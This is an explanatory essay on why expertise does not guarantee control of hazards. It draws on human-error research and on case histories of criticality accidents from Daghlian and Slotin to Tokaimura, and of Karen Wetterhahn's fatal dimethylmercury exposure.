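# Does understanding a hazard guarantee safe control of it? Expertise and control failure in high-risk technical work

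## What it would take for understanding to guarantee control

In safety science, a hazard is a state or source of energy, toxicity or behaviour that can lead to harm, and the harm itself is called an accident. People control a hazard when they reliably keep it within limits, even when someone makes a mistake or equipment breaks. Understanding a hazard does not guarantee this control. The physicist Louis Slotin, for example, died from a hazard he taught others about. Much of the training of pilots, chemists and reactor operators nevertheless rests on the idea that control should depend mostly on knowledge of the hazard.

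A death like his has different implications for three claims that people often confuse. The strongest is that understanding guarantees control. One well-informed victim is enough to refute it. Hardly anyone defends it explicitly, but people rely on it whenever they waive a precaution for a colleague because he knows what he is doing.

Control theory supports another claim, that control needs understanding. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, took from linear systems theory the result that every good controller must be, or possess, a model of the system it controls. They added that a complex process needs a complex controller, and that the designer, the machine or the operator may supply that complexity. The person at the controls therefore need not have the understanding. Someone who warms soup in a microwave oven may know nothing about the radiation inside, but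 an engineer who did know protected them by adding a switch that cuts the power when the door opens.

The most modest claim is that understanding makes control more likely. This is a claim about rates, so no single death counts against it, and a proper test compares people who know more with people who know less over many hours of work. Reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, cited by Vicente and Rasmussen, offer a hint. The damaging errors arose when operators met situations the designers had not anticipated. In normal conditions, trained and experienced operators could often make up for poor displays and controls. But accident files leave out the days on which expertise worked, so they cannot be used to measure how much it helps.

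### Six conditions

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, draw on experience in the nuclear industry and name four necessary conditions for control: a model that predicts what an action will do, a way to observe the state of the system, a means of changing that state, and a preference between wanted and unwanted outcomes. Understanding supplies the model, but the other three conditions can fail even when the model is correct. They also doubt that anyone can yet state sufficient conditions for the safety of a whole plant, because a critic can always point to an unknown sequence of events that would cause an accident. They think this is possible for restricted parts of a system. If they are right, no amount of expertise can strictly guarantee the safety of a whole reactor or aircraft.

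Their scheme treats the controller as one thing. In real work the controlling falls to many people, who forget, defer to managers and reach for the wrong switch, so a study of accidents needs a longer list. It also needs the idea of a barrier, which is anything that stops an error or fault from becoming harm, such as distance, shielding or an independent check. For understanding to yield control, all of the following must hold:

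1. People know the mechanism of harm. A cook who does not know what water does to burning oil may throw water on it.
2. They know the limits of their barriers. A family may trust a smoke alarm to warn of carbon monoxide, which an ordinary smoke alarm cannot detect.
3. Whoever decides holds the knowledge. A mechanic knows that the brakes are worn, and the customer drives away without hearing of it.
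4. The present state is visible in time. A driver who knows all about black ice may see it only when the car is already on it.
5. Pressures permit action. A tired driver knows that she should stop, and has a ferry to catch.
6. People avoid slips, or something catches them. A man who has just taken a pan out of the oven grips the handle with his bare hand.

This list organises the cases in the following sections by which conditions failed in each accident. It is not a theory. Often more than one condition will have failed. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a research review written for a US Department of Defense centre, found that accidents typically develop through a combination of several small failures, of machines and of people. Only the first two conditions describe what most people mean by understanding a hazard.

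### Why practised people still err

Experts often fail to avoid slips, even though this looks like the condition they should meet most easily. The work of Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, explains why. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels at which a skilled person acts. Skill-based behaviour follows an intention but then runs smoothly without conscious control, as when an experienced driver changes gear. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, such as stopping at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. A driver who finds the road flooded has to set a goal, think about how the roads connect, and test a plan in her head before she turns the wheel.

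The label "knowledge-based" can mislead, because it refers to reasoning from a mental model. A physicist with a deep understanding of her apparatus may spend much of the day working at the skill and rule levels, where she doesn't use that understanding. Rasmussen notes that people at the skill level cannot describe what information they are acting on. At the rule level they can, but they may apply a rule outside the conditions for which it holds. He quotes an operator from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who saw a high water level in the pressurizer (a vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit) and took it to mean too much water in the system. The emergency procedure supported that reading, but it was based on accidents the designers had foreseen, and this was a different one.

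The psychologist James Reason sorted errors in a way that fits these levels. He built his model of error on Rasmussen's, as the Surfing Complexity blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) points out. Reason's *Understanding adverse events* (1995) separates failures of execution from failures of planning. A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, such as pressing the wrong button, and a lapse is a forgotten step. Both belong to the skill level. A mistake is a wrong plan, which the person may carry out perfectly, and it comes from either a misapplied rule or faulty reasoning. A violation is a knowing departure from a rule. Someone who commits a violation may understand the hazard very well but depart from the rule because pressure or habit made doing so seem acceptable.

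As people gain practice, they move from reasoning to following rules and then to acting by routine, and the kinds of errors they make change. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital*, a qualitative study with nursing staff, describes two examples. A newly qualified nurse worked out the wrong spacing for "when required" medicines over 24 hours because nobody had properly explained how to do it. This was a mistake that teaching would have prevented. A nurse with more than five years' experience gave a patient co-codamol, a compound painkiller, instead of codeine. She had seen "codeine" on the chart, but she was busy and gave co-codamol out of habit because the patient had been on it since he arrived. Teaching her about codeine would not have prevented this slip. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, explains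 that people who slip usually have the right knowledge and have probably done the task correctly many times, but the routine lets their attention wander.

Changing the equipment does help against slips. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes a 1947 study in which the American researchers Fitts and Jones examined military crashes that investigators had attributed to pilot error. Pilots quite often misread instruments or used the wrong control, especially under heavy workload, and the researchers traced these errors to the cockpit layout. Pilots often noticed such errors before they caused harm, and a crash or near miss usually required other circumstances as well. New displays and control layouts changed how pilots performed without changing what they knew about flying.

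Woods and colleagues infer from research of this kind that, in general, the same factors govern expertise and error. They cite the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote in 1905 that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental source". The habit that led the experienced nurse to the wrong box also lets her get through a medicine round at all. Training cannot completely remove the error while keeping the speed, so an expert's rate of slips may become very low without ever reaching zero.

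### One error in a thousand

Even a very low error rate can make an accident likely over many operations. If a technician makes a dangerous slip once in 1,000 operations, and nothing prevents the slip from causing harm, her chance of completing 1,000 operations safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. Her chance of at least one accident is therefore about 63%. Better training that cuts the rate to 1 in 10,000 reduces that chance to below 10% over the same 1,000 operations. But the best technician may also get the most dangerous work, and after 10,000 operations at the better rate, her chance of at least one accident is again about 63%.

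Now suppose the original rate stays the same, but a second barrier backs up the technician's care. This might be an engineered control built into the equipment, such as an interlock that cuts the power, or an administrative control that depends on people following a rule, such as a check by a colleague. If the barrier fails 1 time in 100, independently of the technician, the two probabilities multiply, and harm follows only once in 100,000 operations.

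| Arrangement | Chance of harm per operation | Chance of harm in 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Technician alone | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Independent second barrier | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| One slip in ten has a cause that also defeats the barrier | about 1 in 9,200 | 10% |
| Every slip has a cause that also defeats the barrier | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

A mediocre but independent barrier helps far more here than a tenfold improvement in skill. The lower rows show how quickly that advantage disappears when the barrier is not independent. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several barriers that engineers had counted as independent. If the colleague who checks the work is at the end of the same night shift, fatigue can cause both the slip and the failure to notice it. Wahlström and Rollenhagen regard common-cause failure as the most serious threat that remains once a plant has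 several layers of defence. Designers can make it rarer by using barriers that work on different principles and keeping them physically apart, but they can never rule it out.

A wrong belief can also be a common cause of failure. Woods and colleagues observe that a person who has misread a situation will omit the right actions and also take wrong ones that fit his misreading. Every safeguard that relies on his judgement then fails at the same time. This matters for experts because others tend to defer to them, and a check by someone who has adopted the expert's view adds little.

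The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Analysts of nuclear plants do try to estimate error rates for real tasks. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted a method in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since compiled data on human error from reactors, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Rasmussen complained in 1983 of premature attempts to quantify human performance, and Woods and colleagues argue that the method relies on assumptions made for purely technical systems, which suit people badly. Woods and Cook say researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make, but are very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be. This uncertainty doesn't affect the argument about independence,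 which holds for any error rate above zero.

### Judging an accident after the fact

Errors that were hard to foresee before an accident look obvious afterwards, and this distorts almost every account of an expert's failure. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) describes an anaesthetist who looked after an elderly patient during emergency surgery to remove a blood clot from an arm. The patient had too little fluid in the circulation, because an earlier diuretic and very high blood sugar had driven water out through the kidneys. But the patient also had signs of heart failure, which often go with too much fluid, and the anaesthetist seems to have assumed that the volume was high. A drug given for high blood pressure then lowered the pressure much further than intended. The patient survived, but tests showed a heart attack had occurred between arrival in the emergency room and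 the end of surgery.

Anaesthetists know what diuretics do, but Cook and Woods use the case to argue that knowledge must also come to mind when it matters. Colleagues who reviewed the case thought the circumstances should have prompted closer monitoring and questions about the patient's fluid volume. They may well have been right, but they knew how the case had ended, and experiments show that knowing an outcome makes it seem more foreseeable.

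In one experiment that Woods and Cook report, anaesthesiologists rated descriptions of care that were identical except for the outcome. They tended to call the care substandard when the patient was harmed and acceptable when he was not, an effect known as outcome bias. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to exaggerate what people could have foreseen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to estimate how likely various outcomes of an event had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it more likely than others did, even though he had told them to ignore that knowledge. Later work found that warning people about the bias does not remove it, and that people misremember what they had expected.

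Woods and Cook recommend local rationality as a corrective. People use what they know to pursue their goals as they see the situation at the time, so their actions usually make sense to them even when they turn out to be wrong. To explain an accident, an investigator has to recover what the person could see, what came to mind, and which goals were in conflict. Taken too far, the idea would excuse everybody, since nearly any act looks reasonable to the person doing it. Woods and colleagues therefore ask for an explicit standard whenever someone calls an action an error. One standard they suggest is what similar practitioners would have done in the same position. After an airliner crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, apparently in part because the pilots had lost track of the autopilot's mode, people in the industry recalled earlier flights on which other crews had made similar errors. On at least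 one of them, the aircraft began an unexpected rapid descent, the ground proximity alarm went off, and the crew broke off the approach and climbed away.

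## Physicists and workers killed by criticality accidents, 1945 to 1999

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It can happen wherever people handle enough uranium-235 or plutonium, whether in a laboratory or a chemical plant. When a neutron splits a nucleus of one of these materials, the nucleus releases energy, radiation and two or three new neutrons. Some of the new neutrons escape, and others enter nuclei that do not split. If an average of exactly one neutron from each split nucleus splits another, the reaction keeps itself going and the material is critical. The reaction dies out if the average is below one and grows if it is above one.

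Whether fissile material becomes critical depends on its shape and surroundings as well as its mass. A ball loses fewer neutrons than a thin sheet of the same mass because fewer of them start near a surface. A worker can therefore make a harmless quantity of solution dangerous by pouring it into a rounder vessel. Material packed around the outside, called a reflector, sends some escaping neutrons back in. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split fissile nuclei more easily, so less than a kilogram of plutonium can become critical in solution, while a lump of metal takes several kilograms.

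### Why nobody can stop the burst

More than 99% of the neutrons from fission appear at the instant a nucleus splits. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from the fragments, mostly seconds later. As long as the chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons, its power usually changes slowly enough for an operator or a machine to step in. Beyond a point called prompt critical, the immediate neutrons alone sustain the reaction. The margin between critical and prompt critical can be tiny. In a shallow tank of uranium solution at Oak Ridge in 1956, it was about 1 mm of liquid, according to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian history of 60 accidents.

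Suppose that the immediate neutrons from each fission cause 1.0002 further fissions on average. In a compact lump of metal, one generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so 100,000 generations pass in a thousandth of a second. Over that time, the number of fissions per generation would grow by a factor of nearly 500 million. In a real accident, heat expands the metal, which lets more neutrons escape and stops the growth. Los Alamos physicists later used a bare uranium sphere called Lady Godiva to produce such bursts on purpose, and each lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash, which is too slow to stop the burst. Separating the pieces quickly can still help, because they may otherwise stay together and go on reacting at lower power.

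### Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

Daghlian and Slotin died after accidents with the same ball of plutonium. It weighed 6.2 kg, consisted of two halves thinly coated with nickel, and was safe to handle on its own. Physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory added reflector by hand to find out how much would make it critical.

On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was the only experimenter present. He was stacking 4.4 kg bricks of tungsten carbide, a dense material that reflects neutrons, around the plutonium ball. As he moved the last brick over the pile, he saw from the neutron counters that it would make the assembly supercritical. He drew back his hand, but the brick slipped and fell onto the centre. He pushed it off and took the pile apart. McLaughlin and colleagues put his dose at 510 rem. Without treatment, a whole-body dose of 400 to 500 rem kills about half of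 the people who receive it. Daghlian died 28 days later. An army guard in the building received about 50 rem.

Daghlian seems to have met every condition in the previous section's list except the last. He knew the mechanism, the decision was his, and his counters showed the danger in time for him to draw the right conclusion. Then he made a slip, and gravity brought the parts of the assembly together. Designers of later machines reversed the arrangement by raising one half of the assembly from below, so that it drops away in an emergency.

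Los Alamos had already had a warning eleven weeks earlier, when experimenters stacked 35.4 kg of uranium blocks in a plastic box and ran water into the tank around it. The box was not watertight, and water probably seeped in among the blocks. The uranium became critical sooner than the experimenters expected. They had no emergency shutdown device, and the valves for filling and draining the tank were 15 feet apart. Three people received nonfatal radiation doses, and the uranium was back in use three days later.

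Louis Slotin, a 35-year-old Canadian physicist, had helped to assemble the core of the first atomic bomb. On 21 May 1946 he was showing several people how to bring a plutonium ball close to criticality between two half-shells of beryllium, which reflects neutrons. He held the upper shell with his thumb in a hole at the top. One edge touched the lower shell, and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver. He had left out the spacers that would have kept the shells from closing. The screwdriver slipped and the shells closed. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The other seven people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

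Slotin's death is harder to call bad luck. He knew how Daghlian had died nine months earlier and what would happen if the shell closed. He had used the screwdriver before without harm, but that is weak evidence of safety when a single failure can kill. More knowledge of plutonium would not have helped him, but a pair of spacers would have kept the shell from closing.

Popular accounts have embellished both accidents, and some describe a near-explosion. The 1946 burst of about 3 × 10^15 fissions released roughly 100 kilojoules, enough to bring 300 ml of water to the boil. The Nagasaki bomb released about a billion times more energy. The nickel coat did not break in either accident. The photograph of the ball among tungsten bricks is a re-enactment.

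The claim that Slotin saved the others by knocking the shell away is partly right. He could not have stopped the first burst, but McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that he separated the shells in perhaps less than half a second, while Daghlian's pile may have stayed together for several seconds. In a later accident at Sarov in Russia, where nobody separated the pieces, the few minutes after the first burst produced about fifty times as many fissions as the burst itself.

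### Moving people away

After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped assembling critical masses by hand. Operators worked by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away, but they still made mistakes. In 1951 an emergency mechanism set off a burst by pulling a uranium cylinder up through water so fast that the flow swung it towards another piece. The accident produced ten times as many fissions as Daghlian's. In 1952 two people independently made the same calculation error, nobody drew the graph that the rules required, and the team brought together too many uranium plates. This burst was also larger than Daghlian's. Nobody received any radiation in either accident.

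The 1952 accident shows the value of a barrier that does not depend on judgement. The second calculation did not provide an independent check, because it failed along with the first. The operators' distance of a quarter of a mile would have protected them whatever they had calculated.

Some laboratories let staff work close to the experiments. One Friday evening in April 1968, two criticality specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory, decided to fit in a second experiment after the day's work. Both had theatre tickets for that evening. They repeated the earlier experiment but filled the hollow uranium core with a polyethylene ball. The senior specialist, who had ten years' experience of handling fissile material, expected the plastic to make little difference. They also left the lower reflector 90 mm above its stop, instead of the 20 mm the procedure required, and did not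 switch the warning instrument back on. The assembly went critical as the senior specialist lowered the heavy upper reflector with a hoist and his junior guided it with both hands. The junior specialist died three days later and the senior one after 54 days.

The investigators blamed overconfidence, haste, and weak control by managers and radiation safety staff. The senior specialist had disregarded a basic rule of his profession, to assume that any unmeasured system is critical. The rule protects experts from errors in their own predictions, so it is most useful when they feel they don't need it.

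McLaughlin and colleagues list 38 accidents in critical experiments and research reactors, where the staff are usually experts in criticality. By their table, these killed twelve people. The 22 accidents they list in processing plants, where the workers are usually not experts, killed nine. Fatal accidents clearly still happened with expert staff, though the totals don't show which group was safer per hour of work, since experimenters approach criticality on purpose.

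### Alexander Zakharov at Sarov

The criticality accident that killed Alexander Zakharov happened in 1997, half a century after Slotin's death, in a building with many safeguards. Zakharov worked at Sarov, the weapons centre formerly called Arzamas-16. *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16* (Klein, 1998), an early study from Los Alamos, reports that he had 20 years' experience of criticality experiments. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001) states that he had carried out several hundred of them.

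On 17 June 1997 Zakharov set out to rebuild an assembly that had worked in 1972, a ball of nested uranium shells, 167 mm across, inside a layer of copper. The old logbook gave the copper an outer diameter of 205 mm, but he copied it as 265 mm. Klein believes that Zakharov read a 0 as a 6. The mistake increased the planned thickness of the copper reflector from 19 mm to 49 mm, and he used the largest shells available, which reached 258 mm. He finished the lower half. Then the first copper shell of the upper half slipped from his gloved hand and dropped onto it.

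He saw a flash, left the hall, closed the door and reported the accident. He told colleagues the exposure would probably kill him. The IAEA puts the average neutron dose to his body at about 14 gray (one gray is at least 100 rem) and the dose to his hands at well over 1,000 gray. He died 66 hours after the accident. The assembly kept reacting for six and a half days, until a team removed most of it with a remotely operated vacuum gripper.

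Zakharov probably knew enough physics for the assembly he thought he was building, but he was actually building a different one. This explains why the reports seem to conflict. Klein calls the experiment unfamiliar, while the IAEA says Zakharov was reportedly working with a well-known system and expected no trouble. The 1972 design was well known, but nobody at Sarov seems to have examined the version on his table, which had about 26 mm of extra copper around its lower half.

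Several barriers should have caught the error:

- The rules required a supervisor in the hall, and Zakharov was alone.
- They also required a neutron counter with an audible signal. Klein, relying on a statement by the Russian minister for atomic energy, reports that it did not work properly.
- An automatic system was meant to end a chain reaction by dropping the lower part of the assembly. It did operate, but too late for the first burst, and the fallen shell went down with the rest.

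The automatic system could pull the upper and lower halves apart, but it could not remove a piece already lying on the lower half, where a slip during hand assembly was likely to leave it. Klein suspects that Zakharov trusted the system to save him, which would mean he did not know its limits.

A calculation would have exposed the wrong diameter. Klein calculated that with the 265 mm reflector, each fission would have led to about 1.1 more with the halves closed and about 1.08 more with a 1 cm gap between them, both far beyond prompt critical. He argues that any colleague reviewing the plan would have asked for such an estimate. He also infers, from circumstantial evidence, that Zakharov was gathering data for an international handbook of criticality safety experiments. Sarov had sent Los Alamos a list of candidate experiments that Zakharov co-wrote, and Los Alamos returned its choices six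 days before the accident. Klein gives the outer diameter for one of them as 265 mm. The wrong figure had apparently passed between the two nuclear weapons laboratories without anyone calculating its effect.

Klein also calls Zakharov headstrong and says he was hurrying to earn extra money. These judgements need some caution, because Klein wrote before the official reports came out and relied on press articles and second-hand accounts. Zakharov had done the same kind of work hundreds of times, and he could have trusted a successful experiment in a logbook without being reckless. The IAEA left the direct causes aside, and its recommendations apply whatever his character was. It concluded that because no organisation can be certain that people will follow procedures, organisations need effective engineered controls wherever a serious accident could occur and should consider automating such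 experiments.

### Twenty-two accidents in processing plants

In a processing plant, fissile material is never supposed to form a critical mass. Workers dissolve, purify and cast it, often within arm's reach. The 22 accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues describe happened in Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan, and all but one involved liquids or slurries. Three survivors lost limbs.

In their review, McLaughlin and colleagues found that human action was the dominant cause of each of the 22 accidents. Every accident had several causes, none was due to equipment failure alone, and supervisors, senior managers and regulators always bore some responsibility. Known physics explained all 22, and the review attributed none to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst, which suggests that gaps in nuclear physics were not the main problem.

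These findings come from criticality specialists, who were partly judging their own profession. They admit that drawing lessons from the files was subjective, because the files seldom included what operators had been thinking. Still, the findings fit the individual cases well.

At the Siberian Chemical Combine near Tomsk in 1978, workers kept plutonium ingots in containers with a cadmium lining and a plastic shell. This engineered control kept the containers from affecting one another, so workers could place any number side by side. But each container had room for more than a critical mass, and only a rule limited it to one ingot at the workstations concerned. The plant assumed that its staff were too proficient and disciplined to exceed the limits by a wide margin.

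Under pressure to finish, one operator asked another for help, against procedure. The helper, who had no written instructions, moved the wrong ingot into a container that was already full. The first operator came back, assumed his colleague had done as he asked, and added more. As he put in the fourth ingot, he saw a flash. He received about 2.5 gray to the body and more than 20 gray to the arms and hands, and surgeons amputated both arms up to the elbow. Seven other people received smaller doses. Both men were trained, but neither knew what was in the container, and a smaller container would have made their mistake harmless.

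The accident at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, also in 1978, comes closest to a failure of analysis. The plant recovered uranium from used reactor fuel. In one step, aluminium nitrate in a washing liquid kept uranium from collecting there. In 1974 safety analysts had recognised that diluting the liquid could lead to criticality, but they wrongly assumed that the flow would also have to stop. Four years later a valve leaked water into the supply tank for about a month, and the diluted liquid led to criticality while it was still flowing.

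Nobody noticed the dilution. One density alarm was broken, and another appeared on the plant's drawings but was missing from the plant. A recorder that would have shown the rising level had run out of paper. Operators did not take the samples the procedure required, and the copy on the plant floor was an old version without that step. About 10 kg of uranium built up in a column that normally held less than 1 kg. McLaughlin and colleagues say the safety evaluation had concentrated too much on the physics and too little on what could go wrong in the plant. The accident produced about 270 times as many fissions as the one that killed Daghlian, but nobody received a significant dose because the equipment was behind shielding.

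A criticality accident in December 1968 killed one person at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. It followed a decision that is hard to explain by ignorance alone. A shift supervisor found that a tank held about 480 g of plutonium, above its limit of 400 g, and that an oily layer floated on top. He had two operators draw off the layer with improvised hoses and a glass bottle, then empty the bottle into a 60-litre vessel. The rules forbade both the improvisation and the vessel. As one operator poured in the second bottleful, he saw a flash and felt heat. He later lost both legs and a hand.

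Everyone evacuated, and instruments recorded a second, weaker burst in the empty room. The supervisor insisted on going back. The radiation control supervisor went with him but forbade him to go further when radiation levels rose. The supervisor tricked him into leaving and went in alone. He seems to have tried to move the vessel or tip its contents down a drain, and he set off a third burst, larger than the others. He received about 2,450 rem and died about a month later.

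The supervisor knew that a chain reaction had occurred, since the alarm had sounded and a colleague had just barred his way, but he may not have known that moving the liquid could start another. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute his death partly to poor understanding of the hazard. They also blame one death, apparently his, on excessive concern to bring a process back within limits before management found out. They conclude that regulations should encourage staff to report such deviations themselves.

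### Why the accidents became rarer

Plants operated for about a decade without a reported accident, while quantities of fissile material were small. As production grew, the rate rose to about one accident a year in each of Russia and the United States around 1960, then fell to about one every ten years. Of the 22 accidents, 15 happened between 1957 and 1965, and six in the next 34 years.

McLaughlin and colleagues give much of the credit to favourable geometry. In a tall, narrow tube or a thin, flat tank, so many neutrons escape through the walls that the liquid it is meant to hold cannot become critical even when the vessel is full. One such cylinder at a plant in Novosibirsk was 13 cm across, so no neutron was more than 6.5 cm from the side. A worker who misreads a label or loses count of batches is still safe. Such vessels cost more and slow production. Before Russia's first accident,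 nearly all its process vessels had other shapes, chosen to maximise output. By 1968 Russian plants had replaced more than 95% of those vessels.

In the same years, managers also appointed specialists who worked only on criticality. Experimenters measured more critical masses, and people who knew the hazard from the laboratory helped to write guides and then national standards for the plants. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed, and the review does not relate the accidents to hours worked or tonnes processed. The improvement still relied on expertise, because specialists had to work out which shapes were safe. Once they had, the protection no longer required the person pouring the liquid to know what they knew.

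Favourable geometry can also fail if a vessel changes shape, and staff who trust the design may stop checking for this. At Novosibirsk in 1997, two flat tanks with a design thickness of 10 cm had bulged to as much as 13 cm in places, and a uranium crust had built up inside them over many years. The plant had also changed to more highly enriched uranium without consulting the regulator. A year earlier, workers had found a uranium deposit in a connected vessel, but nobody looked for others. The tanks became critical several times over two days, though nobody received a significant dose. McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that complacency played a part.

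### Where more understanding would have helped

But McLaughlin and colleagues also say that poor understanding of criticality contributed to several accidents and made the consequences of some worse. In Mayak's first accident, in 1953, operators with no training in criticality safety saw plutonium solution foaming in a vessel and felt the vessel heat up. They reconnected the hose and transferred the solution back to another vessel. They escaped a second burst only because some of the solution had been lost to a trap in the vacuum line.

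The clearest case is Tokaimura in Japan, in September 1999. Three workers at the JCO fuel plant were preparing a uranium solution in batches of 2.4 kg. The licence required them to dissolve the uranium in a fixed vessel and collect the solution in columns too narrow for it to become critical. The company's procedure already departed from the licence by dissolving the uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers went further and poured the solution into a precipitation tank 45 cm across. The tank had a stirrer, and it was much easier to fill the product containers from it than from the columns, whose drain tap was only 10 cm above the floor.

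The tank became critical as workers were pouring in the seventh batch, and the reaction continued for nearly 20 hours. The worker holding the funnel died after 82 days, the one pouring died after 210 days, and a third worker survived.

Forty-five litres of this solution would have been harmless in the columns. McLaughlin and colleagues found that people at every level of the company poorly understood what makes material critical, and did not realise that the same liquid could become critical in the tank. The licence stated that a criticality accident was not credible, so the plant had no proper alarm for one. A short lesson on vessel shape might well have saved two lives here, though it would not have helped Daghlian. Better equipment might also have saved them, as McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The plant owned the right vessels but had left a wide tank within reach, so the choice of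 vessel depended on workers following a rule.

Understanding also helped people end chain reactions safely. At Mayak in December 1965, three years before the supervisor's death, a tank of uranium solution went through repeated bursts after a mix-up over a laboratory result. The response team tracked the radiation from a distance, learned the timing of the bursts, and ruled out draining the tank because it would take too long. After a special briefing, two experienced operators went in separately, for no more than 30 and 60 seconds, to open the way to the tank. The team then waited for the eleventh burst to die down. A senior engineer and physicist walked in and dropped a ball of cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons, into the liquid, disturbing the surface as little as possible. He was out again in about 20 seconds. The reaction stopped, and none of the three received more than 0.3 rem.

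## Experts with one gap in their knowledge: dimethylmercury in 1996 and Castle Bravo in 1954

Louis Slotin knew what would happen if the beryllium shell closed. Karen Wetterhahn, a chemist who died of mercury poisoning in 1997, and the scientists who ran the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 also knew their hazards well. But in each of these two later cases, the experts lacked one piece of knowledge that people's lives depended on, and they did not realise they lacked it.

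### A few drops of dimethylmercury

Wetterhahn was a professor at Dartmouth College and a leading expert on how toxic metals damage cells. In 1996 she was studying how mercury binds to proteins. She used nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that places a sample in a strong magnet and records the radio frequencies to which its atoms respond. Researchers compare these frequencies with those of a standard substance. For mercury, the usual standard was dimethylmercury, a clear, volatile liquid about three times as dense as water.

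Wetterhahn first tried to avoid using dimethylmercury. According to Endicott's *The Trembling Edge of Science*, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, she and her colleague Kent Sugden discussed the safety data sheets, which warned that the liquid passed easily through skin and that small doses could kill. They chose a solution of mercury chloride as the standard instead. The measurements surprised Wetterhahn, and she could not tell whether the standard was inaccurate or the mercury had bound to the protein in an unexpected way. She ordered dimethylmercury to find out. Sugden was too uneasy to handle it, so she did the work herself. The results later showed that the mercury chloride standard had been accurate enough.

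On 14 August 1996 another colleague chilled the sealed vial in ice water to reduce evaporation and opened it for Wetterhahn. She worked under a fume hood, which draws vapour away from the user, and wore goggles, a lab coat and disposable latex gloves. As she transferred the liquid with a pipette, one or more drops fell on the back of her left glove. She cleaned up, took off the gloves and washed her hands.

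About three months later she began having bouts of nausea. The first neurological symptoms appeared 154 days after the spill (Nierenberg, 1998, *Delayed cerebellar disease and death after accidental exposure to dimethylmercury*, a case report in the New England Journal of Medicine). She lost her balance and slurred her speech, and then her sight and hearing began to fail. Her blood contained 4,000 micrograms of mercury per litre, against a normal range of 1 to 8 and a toxic level of about 200. Mercury in a long strand of her hair had risen to more than 4,000 times the normal limit and then slowly declined. This pattern, her notebooks and the dated vials pointed to a single exposure on 14 August.

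Nierenberg estimated the original dose from the mercury level in Wetterhahn's blood. Her 4.2 litres of blood held about 17 mg of mercury. The body converts dimethylmercury to methylmercury, and only about 5% of an absorbed dose of methylmercury stays in the blood, so her whole body held about 336 mg of mercury. People lose half of it in roughly 75 days, and about 150 days had passed since the spill, so she had absorbed about four times as much. That is 1,344 mg, the amount in 0.44 ml of the liquid. About 400 mg is enough to kill. The estimate is rough, but it suggests a spill closer to nine drops than to the one or two in many accounts.

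Doctors gave her succimer, a drug that binds mercury. The mercury in her urine rose from 257 to 39,800 micrograms a day, but her condition did not improve. She became unresponsive on 6 February 1997, about three weeks after the first neurological symptoms, and died on 8 June.

Research on mice suggests that succimer works best within a few days of exposure. Wetterhahn had no reason to seek treatment then, because she felt nothing and believed her glove had protected her. Her mistaken belief about the glove left her skin unprotected and also led her to miss the chance of early treatment.

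### Gloves that nobody had tested

After Wetterhahn's diagnosis, Dartmouth sent the seven types of disposable glove in her laboratory to an independent testing company. Dimethylmercury passed through latex in 15 seconds or less, perhaps instantly, and through the other disposable gloves as quickly. A laminated plastic glove resisted it for at least four hours. Wetterhahn had asked her colleagues to warn other scientists. While she was still in a coma, Blayney, Winn and Nierenberg (1997) published the latex result in *Handling dimethylmercury*, a letter to a chemists' weekly, and advised wearing the laminate glove under a heavy-duty one.

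Before the accident, chemists could consult three safety data sheets for the compound. The supplier that sold it to Wetterhahn recommended "rubber gloves", and the manufacturer recommended neoprene, a synthetic rubber. A third company advised "chemically impervious gloves", which do not exist, because every glove lets some chemicals through. Michael Blayney, Dartmouth's safety director, told Endicott that nobody had tested any glove against dimethylmercury. Even neoprene gloves might not have saved her. OSHA's *Dimethylmercury* (1998), a bulletin from the US workplace safety agency, lists neoprene among the materials the liquid penetrates almost instantly.

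Wetterhahn's main failure was on the second of the six conditions for control, because she did not know the limits of her barrier. Chemists had also underestimated the poison. One Dartmouth professor said they had rated its danger at ten out of ten and now considered it off the scale. Sugden, who had refused to handle the liquid, looked at what remained in the vial and at first assumed Wetterhahn could not have absorbed enough to explain her illness.

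The accident record had been reassuring, but it was weak evidence that gloves protected people from dimethylmercury. Two laboratory workers died in 1865 after helping to make the compound for the first time, and another chemist died in the early 1970s. No other deaths were known, but few people used the compound. Estimates of its users run from about 20 research groups to about 100 laboratories, many of which would have needed it only occasionally. Nobody had counted how often a drop had landed on a glove.

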